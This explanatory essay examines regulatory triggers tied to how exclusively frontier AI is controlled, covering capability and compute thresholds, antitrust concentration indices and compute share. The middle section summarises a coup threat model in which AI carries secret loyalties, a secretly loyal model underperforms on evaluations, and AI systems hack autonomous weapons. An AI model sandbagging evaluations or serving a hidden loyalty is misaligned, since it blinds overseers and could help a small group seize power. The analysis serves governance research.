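# Triggers based on who controls frontier AI and how exclusively

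## What these triggers measure and what capability thresholds leave out

A trigger is a rule that imposes a duty once a measured quantity crosses a stated line. A control-based trigger imposes duties on the holder of frontier AI when few others hold anything comparable. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, including unreleased ones, and the holder is the person, company or government body that decides how people may use a system. Most triggers in AI policy today depend instead on what a model can do, how much computing power went into training it, or how much money its developer earns or spends. Control-based triggers address power concentration, in which a small group gains so much economic, political or military power through AI that others can no longer check it. Few such triggers exist. The candidate measures are a developer's market share, its share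 of computing power, its lead over competitors, its exclusive access to a capability, and dependence on a single government client.

### The same model in ten hands and in one

Suppose ten rival organisations each run a model that can find and exploit weaknesses in most of the world's software within hours. An evaluator tests any one of these models on a series of hacking tasks and records its score. If nine of the organisations then go bankrupt or a government shuts them down, the remaining model will get the same score on the same tasks, even though only one organisation now has this capability.

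When ten organisations had the model, a director who wanted to break into a defence ministry faced nine others that could find the same holes, patch them and recognise the attack. The one organisation that still has the model faces no such opposition. The danger that someone will use the model to seize power has therefore increased, but the test could not have shown this.

Some risks are greater when ten organisations hold frontier AI instead of one. A thief has ten sets of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) to target, and a criminal seeking help with a pathogen has ten public services to try to trick. A count of holders therefore cannot replace a capability test, and a regulator worried about both concentrated control and misuse needs both measures.

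### The four parts of a trigger

Every trigger has a quantity, a threshold, an observer and a consequence. In the European Union's AI Act, for example, one quantity is the computing power used to train a general-purpose model, and its threshold is 10^25 operations. The observer is initially the developer, who must notify the European Commission. The consequence is a legal presumption that the model has "high impact capabilities", which brings extra duties.

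A rule can change substantially even when the quantity it measures stays the same. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first version of its safety policy in September 2023. The policy set capability levels and committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, as the research organisation GovAI recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 Anthropic kept capability thresholds but dropped the pledge to pause. One executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The number and strength of rivals had thus affected what the policy required, but Anthropic was still measuring the capability of its own models.

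### Capability and training-compute thresholds

A capability threshold is a trigger that depends on what a model can do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' published safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine. These thresholds most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Some companies add persuasion, deception or loss of control. None of the twelve companies lists concentration of power as a threat.

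The measures these thresholds trigger fit those threats. Eleven of the twelve policies cover the security of model weights, all twelve cover deployment safeguards, and eight set conditions for halting development. These measures keep a dangerous capability away from outsiders or keep the model itself from doing harm. They don't increase the number of actors who hold the capability, and tight security on model weights tends, if anything, to keep that number small.

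Companies adopted these policies voluntarily, but lawmakers have since built on them. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to define risk tiers in terms of model capabilities.

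Because capability tests leave so much room for argument, lawmakers have often used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required reports on models above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, combined the 10^26 line with a training cost of more than $100 million. Unlike these, the EU's 10^25 line is in force.

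*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that a developer can estimate training compute before the run starts and that others can verify it. It also cautions that compute is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk, and that rules based on stacked proxies tend to drift from their purpose. For instance, more efficient training methods produce strong models below a compute threshold.

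These triggers are even further from measuring concentration of control, since neither compute nor capability depends on who else has a comparable model. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission consider some broader facts when it classifies a model, including the number of users. But a model that one company keeps entirely for itself has hardly any users, so that criterion would count against classifying it.

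### Why the number of holders bears on a seizure of power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, makes the fullest argument for caring about how many actors control frontier AI. Its starting point is that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, whose ability to refuse spreads power through a society. AI systems that surpass top human experts and can run weapons and robots would remove the need for their cooperation.

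The report describes three ways in which such systems could help a small group seize a state. An AI workforce in the army or the civil service could openly obey a single leader. Someone, such as a company's chief executive, could give AI systems a secret loyalty that auditors cannot find. Or a few people could have exclusive access to superior capabilities in weapons design, hacking, strategy and persuasion. Control-based triggers mostly concern exclusive access, which Davidson and his co-authors expect to arise both between AI projects and inside them.

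They expect fewer projects to compete at the frontier. By April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a hard test of scientific knowledge. Training costs keep rising, and the report cites an estimate that the largest training run will cost more than $1 billion by the start of 2027. High fixed costs and a low cost of serving each extra customer tend to produce a natural monopoly. The first project to automate AI research might then pull far ahead of the rest, and a government might merge the remaining projects for security. Leads would also matter more, because developers use new models internally for months before releasing them, and a few months could be an enormous gap when progress is fast.

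A less familiar argument concerns concentration of control inside a project. In 2025, many employees of a leading lab could use its newest models with few safeguards, while the public got a restricted version later. Davidson and his co-authors expect employees' access to narrow as models grow more dangerous. A chief executive could still demand an exemption, citing productivity, as could a head of state, citing national security. Once AI systems do the research, many of the employees who might have noticed something wrong will no longer be there. A leader could even instruct a secretly loyal model to underperform on evaluations, and a capability threshold could then miss the capabilities it is meant to detect.

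The report describes two main routes from exclusive access to a coup. The group's AI systems could develop and build autonomous weapons without human workers who might raise the alarm, or they could hack into autonomous weapons that the state's army had already deployed. Controlling part of the armed forces might be enough, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other units from intervening.

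This argument describes how such a coup could happen, but nobody has staged one, and Davidson et al. state that each risk factor depends on capabilities far beyond those of early 2025. The case for control-based triggers depends mainly on how well rivals of similar strength check one another, and the report offers only partial support on this point. Davidson et al. judge the risk "significantly higher" with a sole project but still serious with several, because executives or officials at any one of them could abuse their position. A rule that counts projects would also miss control narrowing to fewer people within each project. Their proposed remedies go beyond counting projects: internal rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties, wider sharing of capabilities, and military procurement from several suppliers.

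A coup is also only one possible form of power concentration. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, offer a broader definition with three conditions. First, AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, the ability to get the outcomes it favours even when others resist. Second, the actor must use that power to disempower a majority of people through politics, the economy, force or control over information. Third, the disempowerment must become entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A company that grows very rich from AI meets only the first condition, and a government that uses AI to repress its opponents but then loses power does not meet the third.

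The definition suggests when a trigger should operate. Disempowerment is usually clear only once it has happened, and after entrenchment there may be no regulator able to act. A useful trigger therefore has to operate during acquisition. Critics of control-based triggers can fairly object that the holder may have done nothing wrong at that stage and may simply be good at building AI.

Stead and Hobbs also describe routes to power that a measure of exclusivity would miss. A government might combine ordinary AI with a large security apparatus. A developer might make its systems available to everyone and still capture nearly all the profit.

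### A capability threshold that mentions the balance of power

Capability thresholds can take power into account, and the best evidence is the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). One threshold covers AI systems that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power", such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now, Anthropic tests for this capability only in AI research.

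Anthropic will treat the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. The second case requires the company to observe or expect progress at twice both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration.

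In the policy's worked example, compute grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, which gives a ninefold gain in what Anthropic calls effective scale. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, so the gain becomes 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Anthropic clarified the wording to reach this version. Its notes on the policy's successive versions (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledge that readers could have taken an earlier text to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which is much easier to do.

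Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer at this threshold make a strong argument that even insiders with the highest access could not use its systems to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require controls on staff "up to and including the company's CEO". The recommendation directly concerns concentration inside a company, and few other published rules come so close to the danger that Davidson and his co-authors describe. However, it is meant for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following such recommendations unilaterally. The company's own plan is to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for signs of trouble, including suspicious conduct by insiders.

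On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its share offering prospectus that it had met the threshold, as Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. The company based the decision on what it expected of future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

Five days earlier, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the line. Zinner adds that the margin was narrow, since Anthropic had reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two and METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private figures. Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter. METR disclosed in the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic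 in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

The case of the ten holders also applies to the doubling test, which compares Anthropic with a baseline drawn from its own record and expectations. If Anthropic doubled its pace, it would meet the threshold whether every rival had also doubled its pace over the same months or had stood still. Only in the second case would Anthropic be pulling away from everyone else and the balance of power be shifting. Anthropic does take account of rivals elsewhere in the policy, in an appendix of commitments that depend on whether it has a significant lead.

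Caution about capability can make control more exclusive. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Such a pause lowers the risk that outsiders misuse a model, but it also lengthens the time in which only the developer and those it chooses can use the newest one. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay in which Anthropic's chief executive announced the pause, proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. None of these headings concerns how many organisations hold the most capable systems.

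### Size triggers

A size trigger falls between triggers on the model and triggers on control. It depends on a developer's own revenue or spending, regardless of what its rivals have. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the most developed case for one in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Their sample statute would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to in the current one. They call the wording "simply illustrative" and would also consider a threshold based only on compute spending.

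They argue in part that training compute has become a poor guide to capability. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons before it answers and does better the longer it runs. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, though it almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold. Compute is also hard to count. A legislator would have to decide whether to include failed training runs or the compute used to generate synthetic training data, and different states might decide differently.

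They object to capability triggers because a law that applies only once a developer knows its model has a dangerous property gives the developer a reason not to investigate, and not to publish what it finds. The public still depends heavily on developers for that knowledge. A spending threshold removes this incentive, since a company's accounts look the same whether or not it tests for bioweapons knowledge. But a firm near the threshold might reclassify some of its research costs to stay below it.

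Ball and Ramakrishnan also point to risks that are not tied to any single model. A foreign government may steal an important algorithm, an employee may sabotage a safety system, or a company may quietly abolish an internal check on its leaders. The last example matters for power concentration because it concerns who controls the developer. A regulator with duties over the whole company could act on it, but a model-based regulator might have no grounds to.

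In their view, a high threshold also helps by sparing start-ups the cost of compliance, which reduces the pressure that regulation can put on a market to concentrate. But this would be a side effect of the rule, which still contains no measure of concentration.

SB 53 already combines a size trigger with a compute trigger. A developer is a "frontier developer" if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is "large", and must publish a safety framework, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

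Neither design measures exclusivity. If the ten organisations from the opening case each spend $2 billion a year on research, the billion-dollar rule covers all ten. If nine then close, the last one still spends $2 billion and owes the same duties. A revenue threshold can do worse, because a government project that sells nothing has no revenue to count, and a company that withdrew its best models from sale to reserve them for its own use would earn less the following year and move closer to exemption.

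## Market share and the concentration measures of antitrust law

Competition law already has what a size trigger lacks, a number that goes up when a rival disappears. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is the sum of the squared percentage shares of all firms in a market:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Each s is one firm's market share in percent, and n is the number of firms. The index is close to 0 when many small firms split a market, and it reaches 10,000 (100²) when one firm has the whole market.

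Suppose five firms have shares of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10%. The squares of these shares are 900, 625, 400, 225 and 100, which add up to an index of 2,250. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same figure, here about 4.4. This market is therefore a little more concentrated than one with five equal firms, which would score 2,000. The largest firm has three times the share of the smallest but adds nine times as many points, because squaring gives large firms extra weight.

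If two of the firms merge, the index rises by twice the product of their shares, because (a + b)² exceeds a² + b² by 2ab. A merger of the two smallest firms would add 300 points (2 × 15 × 10) and bring the index to 2,550, the same as in a market of 3.9 equal firms.

If ten rivals hold the same hacking model and have equal market shares, the HHI is 1,000. When nine of them close, it rises to 10,000, but the capability test could not detect the change.

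### How merger law uses the index

The US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission review mergers under their joint 2023 Merger Guidelines. Under *Guideline 1*, a market is highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is above 1,800. The agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the HHI by more than 100 and leaves either the HHI above 1,800 or the merged firm with more than 30% of the market.

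The merger in the example easily meets the 1,800 test, even though the new firm would have only 25% of the market. If a firm with 30% bought one with 1%, it would cross the 30% line but add only 60 points to the index, so no presumption would arise. The Department of Justice's explanatory page *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) classifies markets between 1,000 and 1,800 points as moderately concentrated.

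The merging firms can rebut the presumption, for instance with evidence that new competitors would soon enter the market. The further market share and concentration exceed the thresholds, the stronger that evidence has to be. This approach dates to *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), in which the Supreme Court held that courts must block a merger that gives one firm an undue market share and significantly increases concentration, unless evidence rebuts the presumption. The Court did not specify the smallest share that would be undue, but it said that 30% was clearly enough.

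The agencies set the threshold for a highly concentrated market at an HHI of 1,800 in 1982, raised it to 2,500 in 2010 and returned it to 1,800 in 2023. A market with a constant HHI of 2,250 was therefore highly concentrated in 2005, was not in 2015, and is again today. The agencies justified the 2023 change by citing experience and evidence since 2010. Critics reply that the agencies have not shown this evidence, and that studies of past mergers are too imprecise to settle where the threshold belongs. They add that the 1963 merger would have raised the HHI by roughly 600 points, so the case gives little support for a threshold of a 100-point increase.

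The guidelines remained in use after the change of president in 2025. Ferguson (2025), the FTC's new chairman, told staff in *Merger Guidelines* to keep using them until the agencies adopt revisions, arguing that guidelines become worthless to businesses and courts if they change with every administration. WilmerHale's *Here to Stay?* (2025) reports that the Justice Department gave its staff the same instruction that day. The department still had the text on its website in August 2026.

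The presumption would probably outlive the guidelines, since it rests on a Supreme Court judgment, but its exact thresholds are less secure. Covington's *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025) reports that almost all the courts that have cited the 2023 text did so for points already in earlier versions, most prominently the presumption.

### Large firms that have not merged

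Merger rules apply only when companies combine. When a firm has grown large by itself, a court needs more than its market share to find a violation. Section 2 of the US Sherman Act makes it illegal to monopolise a market, and the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Grinnell Corp.* (1966) that this offence requires monopoly power that the firm gained or kept deliberately, rather than through a better product, business skill or luck.

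Market share is evidence of monopoly power. In a 1945 case against the aluminium producer Alcoa, Judge Learned Hand wrote that 90% was enough for a monopoly, that 60 or 64% was doubtful, and that 33% was certainly not enough. A company that reached 90% simply by making the best product would have committed no offence.

EU law likewise prohibits abusing a dominant position but not holding one. The EU's Court of Justice held in *AKZO v Commission* (1991) that a 50% share is evidence of dominance except in unusual circumstances. In *Michelin v Commission* (1983), it ruled that a dominant firm has a "special responsibility" not to let its conduct damage competition, whatever the reasons for its dominance. Such a firm may not use some tactics open to smaller rivals, such as certain loyalty rebates. This duty is the closest general competition law comes to a control-based trigger. But no one announces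 when the duty begins, so a firm may learn that it was dominant only when the European Commission or a court rules on its conduct, often years later.

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) avoids this delay with fixed thresholds. It covers "gatekeepers", large companies whose platforms stand between businesses and their customers. The Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets thresholds for both size and reach. For size, the company needs an annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion. For reach, it needs at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU, also over three years, on one of the kinds of service the Act lists.

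The European Commission doesn't have to define a market or prove any abuse to designate a company as a gatekeeper. The company can rebut the presumption that it is one, but bears the burden of proof. Gatekeepers must follow a list of rules, including a ban on ranking their own services above those of rivals.

The DMA's presumption works much like a size trigger, because none of its thresholds is a market share. A service with 45 million users passes the reach test whether it has five equal rivals or none.

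After an investigation, the Commission can also designate a company that falls short of the figures, and this second route does involve comparison. In June 2026 it reached the preliminary view that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure are gatekeepers, although neither met the user and revenue criteria. They are the largest and second-largest cloud providers in the EU, according to The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026). By October the Commission had a draft decision and planned to designate them in November, according to Stan's *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

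The DMA's list of services does not name AI assistants, but Hausfeld's *Regulating artificial intelligence* describes two ways the Act could still apply to them. The list includes "virtual assistants", which might cover ChatGPT or Claude, and a gatekeeper that builds AI into a service already under the Act has to follow the rules for that service. The European Commission left the list unchanged, without adding generative AI, when it finished its official review of the DMA in April 2026 (*Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925*). According to Tech Policy Press' *What the EU’s First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes*, the Commission thought broad amendments were premature after only two years of active enforcement.

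In June 2026 large technology companies were giving the Commission user numbers for their AI assistants, which could lead to gatekeeper designation under the DMA (Crofts, 2026, *AI assistants face EU review for possible ‘gatekeeper’ designation*). At the end of July a Commission spokesman called gatekeeper status for ChatGPT and the gaming platform Roblox "possible", though he may have been referring to a different law (Bonini, 2026, *ChatGPT and Roblox in the EU’s sights*). A month later the Commission designated both services under the Digital Services Act (DSA) instead (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). At the end of the summer no AI assistant was a gatekeeper under the DMA.

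The DSA deals with the risks that online services pose to users and society, not with competition. ChatGPT now counts as a "very large online search engine", a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function. The designation requires the company to assess and reduce risks, pay for independent audits, give researchers access to data and publish regular reports (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). The DSA gives newly designated services four months to comply, so these duties begin at the end of December 2026. They depend on ChatGPT's number of users, not its market share.

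### The index applied to AI

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the HHI for the steps in the supply of AI, from the minerals in chips to the models that people use. The table gives the results for the steps nearest to the models. The last column is 10,000 divided by the HHI.

| Step | Leading share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | 19% (largest firm) | 1,149 | 8.7 |
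| Cloud services | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (largest firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Leading-edge lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1.0 |

Models and cloud services both fall below the 1,800 threshold. Akimitsu concludes that public debate about AI competition mostly concerns the least concentrated part of the supply chain. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, does about 90% of the advanced packaging, which joins logic and memory into a finished AI chip. ASML, a Dutch company, makes all the machines that print the most advanced circuits. Further back in the supply chain, China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal that chipmakers need, and the index for it is 9,804. US merger law can't do much about companies and refineries in other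 countries, so governments use export controls and industrial policy instead. None of these figures measures who holds the finished computing power.

The shares come from very different sources. Those for cloud services are shares of 2025 revenue, which Akimitsu uses as a stand-in for installed capacity. Akimitsu squares only the shares of firms that a source names, so each index is a lower bound. For packaging, the calculation is 90² = 8,100. If a single competitor did the other 10% of packaging, the index would be 8,200.

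The figure for models has the weakest basis. It covers a single day, 20 July 2026, on OpenRouter, a service through which software developers can send requests to many companies' models. OpenRouter counts usage in tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. The largest provider had 19% of tokens, and no other reached 16%.

Akimitsu calls the figure a proxy and warns that it's a snapshot from one platform. The figure probably makes the market look more open than it is, since developers who use OpenRouter have chosen a service that makes switching easy. The data leave out customers with direct contracts, such as a bank that buys from one developer, and people who use the ChatGPT app, including the 159.1 million Europeans who search with ChatGPT.

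The index is even lower, about 490, when calculated from each developer's share of the "frontier models" released in 2025. That is equivalent to 20 developers with equal shares. But the data, from the research organisation Epoch AI, include 164 such models. Few of them can have been among the most capable in the world, and each counts the same as a company's best system.

The concentration index is much higher when developers are grouped by country. Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, drew about 66% of the activity on OpenRouter in July 2026, and models from US developers drew 33%. The squares of those two shares add up to 5,445, almost five times the index by firm from the same data. Measured by releases, the index by country rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026, but the 2026 figure is based on only 23 models from the first seven months of the year.

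The right grouping depends on who can direct the developers. If a government could order every developer on its territory to give it priority, the number of independent holders would be closer to two than to nine. If it could not, the index by country would overstate concentration. A developer that has published its model's weights cannot cut anyone off from the model, so its market share shows how popular the model is but not how much control the developer has over its use.

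A market with a low index in one month may also have a strong tendency to concentrate. According to Akimitsu's summary, the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argued in 2025 that economies of scale and scope in computing power, data and talent push the market for large general-purpose models toward concentration. Scale matters because training is a fixed cost. Suppose that training a model costs $1 billion and serving each customer costs $20 a year. A developer with 100 million customers needs $30 from each to break even in a year, and one with 10 million needs $120. The larger developer can make a profit at $40, far below its rival's break-even price. Scope works in a similar way, because the same chips, data and researchers can support a chatbot, a coding tool and a search engine.

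The advantage can also accumulate. According to Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, better access to computing power produces better models, which attract customers whose payments finance more computing power. The OpenRouter data are some evidence that this had not led to a monopoly by the summer of 2026, at least among developers who shop around, but they don't show whether it will. Akimitsu expects the usage figures to change quickly, so a regulator that relied on the index would have to recalculate it often.

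### Where the market ends

A firm's market share depends on which products are counted in the market. US antitrust agencies often decide this by imagining a single firm that controls all the products in a proposed market. If that firm could profitably raise prices by a small amount, usually about 5%, the products form a market. If too many customers would switch to other products, the proposed market is too narrow and the agencies have to add those products.

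Akimitsu argues that this problem hardly arises in AI, because users cannot do without any step in the supply chain. That is convincing for lithography machines, which have no substitute, but less so for models, because whether one model can replace another depends on the job. A company can choose among dozens of models to sort customer emails, but may have only one or two to choose from if it wants to find unknown weaknesses in an operating system.

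An invented market with six developers, A to F, shows how much depends on the choice. A and B have the best models and charge $10 per million tokens. C charges $4 and also has a free app that is very popular with the public. D, E and F charge $2.

| How the market is drawn | A | B | C | D | E | F | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 20% | 15% | 10% | 20% | 20% | 15% | 1,750 |
| Revenue | 40% | 30% | 8% | 8% | 8% | 6% | 2,728 |
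| Users | 20% | 5% | 60% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 4,100 |
| Tokens, best models only | 57% | 43% | – | – | – | – | 5,102 |

The market's concentration index is below the 1,800 line when shares are measured in tokens, and no firm has more than 20%. The index is well above the line when shares are measured in revenue, and A has 40%. C is the dominant firm by number of users, although its model is not one of the best. Only two developers make the best models, and the index is higher still if the market is limited to those models.

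Each way of counting is reasonable for some purpose. Revenue matters for who can pay for the next training run, and users matter for who could influence what the public believes. The last row matters for the danger that a director uses a hacking model against a ministry. A market includes the products buyers could switch to, but rivals are a check on power only if they can detect and stop the attack. A model that is 90% as good might be a fine substitute for a customer but useless to the ministry's defenders.

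*Guideline 1* allows the agencies to use a simpler measure, the number of significant competitors, when shares are difficult to calculate or there is a wide gap between the main competitors and the small ones. In the invented market, that number is two for the best models, and finding it doesn't require choosing between tokens and revenue. But someone still has to decide how good a model must be to count. In a merger case, the parties argue over that boundary before a judge, with expert witnesses on both sides. A trigger that applied automatically would need the boundary written into the rule before anybody knew what the next generation of models could do.

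### From market share to power

Even with an agreed market boundary, many economists would hesitate to draw conclusions from the index. Akimitsu summarises two warnings from 2019. Steven Berry and colleagues objected to reviving a discredited method that inferred market power directly from concentration, and insisted on studying each industry separately. Carl Shapiro argued that it matters why concentration rose, since it may rise because efficient firms win customers, as they should under competition. A national figure may also not match any market in which customers choose. For example, Esteban Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues found that concentration in US product markets rose nationally between 1990 and 2014 but fell locally.

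Economists on the other side cite a study by Jan De Loecker and colleagues, who estimated that the average markup of US firms over their costs rose from 21% in 1980 to 61%. But a study by Lanier Benkard and colleagues found that the median HHI in narrowly defined product markets fell between 1994 and 2019. Economists disagree largely about how to define markets and measure costs.

These warnings are about prices and profit margins, and not all of them apply to a rule about control. Why a developer pulled ahead matters a great deal if the complaint is that it harmed its customers, but much less if the fear is that its director could break into a defence ministry unopposed. A lead won by better engineering would be just as useful for such a break-in as one won by buying up rivals.

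The problem of boundaries does carry over, and so does a version of the problem of inference, because a market with many firms may have few checks on any one of them. Nine rivals do not protect against the tenth if none of them is looking for an attack, and they protect less if they all rent computers from the same company. Marciniak points out that several nominally separate models may depend on one cloud provider, chip supplier or distribution platform, so an apparent variety of products can hide concentrated power over infrastructure.

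A more basic limitation of the merger presumption as a trigger is that it applies only to mergers. If nine of the ten holders go bankrupt, the index jumps from 1,000 to 10,000, but neither agency has a transaction to review. The same is true if one developer automates its research and grows from 20% to 60% of the market by building better models. *Guideline 1* covers a rival's exit only if a merger threatens to cause it. Large AI companies also often form close ties without merging, through partnerships in which a cloud company provides a developer with money and computing power. The FTC examined such partnerships in a 2025 study. Merger law does help in one way, by requiring companies to notify the agencies of large deals in advance.

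Competition authorities also have a different aim. US merger law prohibits deals that may substantially lessen competition, and the agencies look for higher prices, worse products, lower wages and slower innovation. A secret loyalty in a military AI system wouldn't raise prices or violate antitrust law, so an official who discovered one would have to refer it to another authority. Conversely, a monopoly over chatbots for restaurant bookings might overcharge millions of people without helping anyone seize a state.

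The two kinds of power are nevertheless connected. Akimitsu cites the economist Luigi Zingales, who argued in 2017 that a firm with market power has the means and good reason to seek political influence, which helps it protect its market. Marciniak describes a less visible process, in which a company's contracts and technical standards begin to work like public rules. A model provider, for instance, decides what research its terms permit and whose accounts to suspend. Marciniak thinks the risk to people's rights is greatest when a service is important to social or economic life, its provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and no effective review exists. Market share bears only on how hard the provider is to replace, so Marciniak regards competition enforcement as necessary but insufficient and would add, among other things, public research capacity and enforceable rights to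 a review.

Unreleased models are the hardest case for any measure based on sales, because a model used only inside the company that developed it generates no sales. Suppose that developer A in the invented market builds a far better model and keeps it to itself while still selling the old one. Its share of revenue stays at 40% and the index at 2,728. If A then stops selling altogether to devote all its computers to the new model, its share falls to zero. The index rises to 3,133, but B is now the leading firm, with half of the remaining revenue, so a regulator relying on these measures would investigate B.

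### What an imperfect presumption is good for

A supporter of concentration measures can accept most of these objections and still want a numerical threshold. In merger law, the presumption determines which mergers get close scrutiny and who has to produce evidence, and the firms can still win by showing why their case is different. The agencies defend it as "a highly administrable and useful tool", and courts have used it since 1963 despite its crudeness. A rule for frontier AI could likewise use market share only to decide which developers must answer questions, such as who inside the company can use its best models and for what, without implying that they had done anything wrong.

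This reply is good as far as it goes, because the two errors differ so much in the harm they do. A developer the rule wrongly covers loses some time and has to show a regulator documents it would rather keep private, whereas the rule might miss a developer that has the only system of its kind.

But a share-based rule systematically misses developers that keep their best systems to themselves, and a company could avoid questions by selling less. The figures also lag. The DMA's presumption relies on three years of user numbers, while Davidson and his co-authors worry about leads of a few months.

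The Commission's approach to Amazon and Microsoft suggests a partial remedy. Officials could pursue both companies based on an investigation of their actual position, even though neither had reached the numerical thresholds. A similar power over AI developers would let a regulator examine a company with no market share, but only if someone had told the regulator what the company was running.

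## Share of computing power

A model that its developer keeps private earns no revenue but still needs chips to run. Compute share, the fraction of a stated stock of AI computing power that one holder owns or can use, could therefore reveal a developer that market share misses. Hardware is also easier to track than algorithms. Akimitsu cites a 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues, who observe that outsiders can detect and count computing power and that suppliers can withhold it.

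The measure is a fraction, so a rule has to settle whose chips go on top and which chips make up the total underneath.

### Which chips make up the total

AI chips differ greatly in speed, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts them into "H100-equivalents", named after a widely used Nvidia chip. The conversion divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The ratio ignores memory, bandwidth and software. Epoch AI considers it most accurate for training, where raw speed is usually the bottleneck.

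The total also depends on whether it includes chips that have been sold but are not yet running. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million of these were running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. OpenAI was using roughly 1.7 million, which is 8.5% of all the chips sold, 11% of those running if installation takes three months, and 14% if it takes six. A trigger set at 10% would therefore catch OpenAI under either installation time, but not if the total included every chip sold.

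A regulator could also count only the newest chips. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that Nvidia's B300 brought in most of the company's AI revenue by January 2026, while the H100's share had fallen below 10%. Suppose a company has 2 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, including 1.5 million of the 5 million that come from the latest generation. It has 10% of all computing power but 30% of the newest. Its share of the newest chips better indicates whether it can carry out the largest training runs, while its share of all chips better indicates how many copies of a finished model it can run compared with others.

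The result depends even more on whether a company's share is measured against the world's computing power or its own country's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A Chinese company with half of that would have less than 3% of the world total and half of China's. The national share is the better measure of whether a company could overpower its own government, since chips in other countries do little to protect that government. However, Epoch does not yet track where chips are. Its Chinese estimate also leaves out smuggled chips, which may have exceeded 100,000 in 2024, and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

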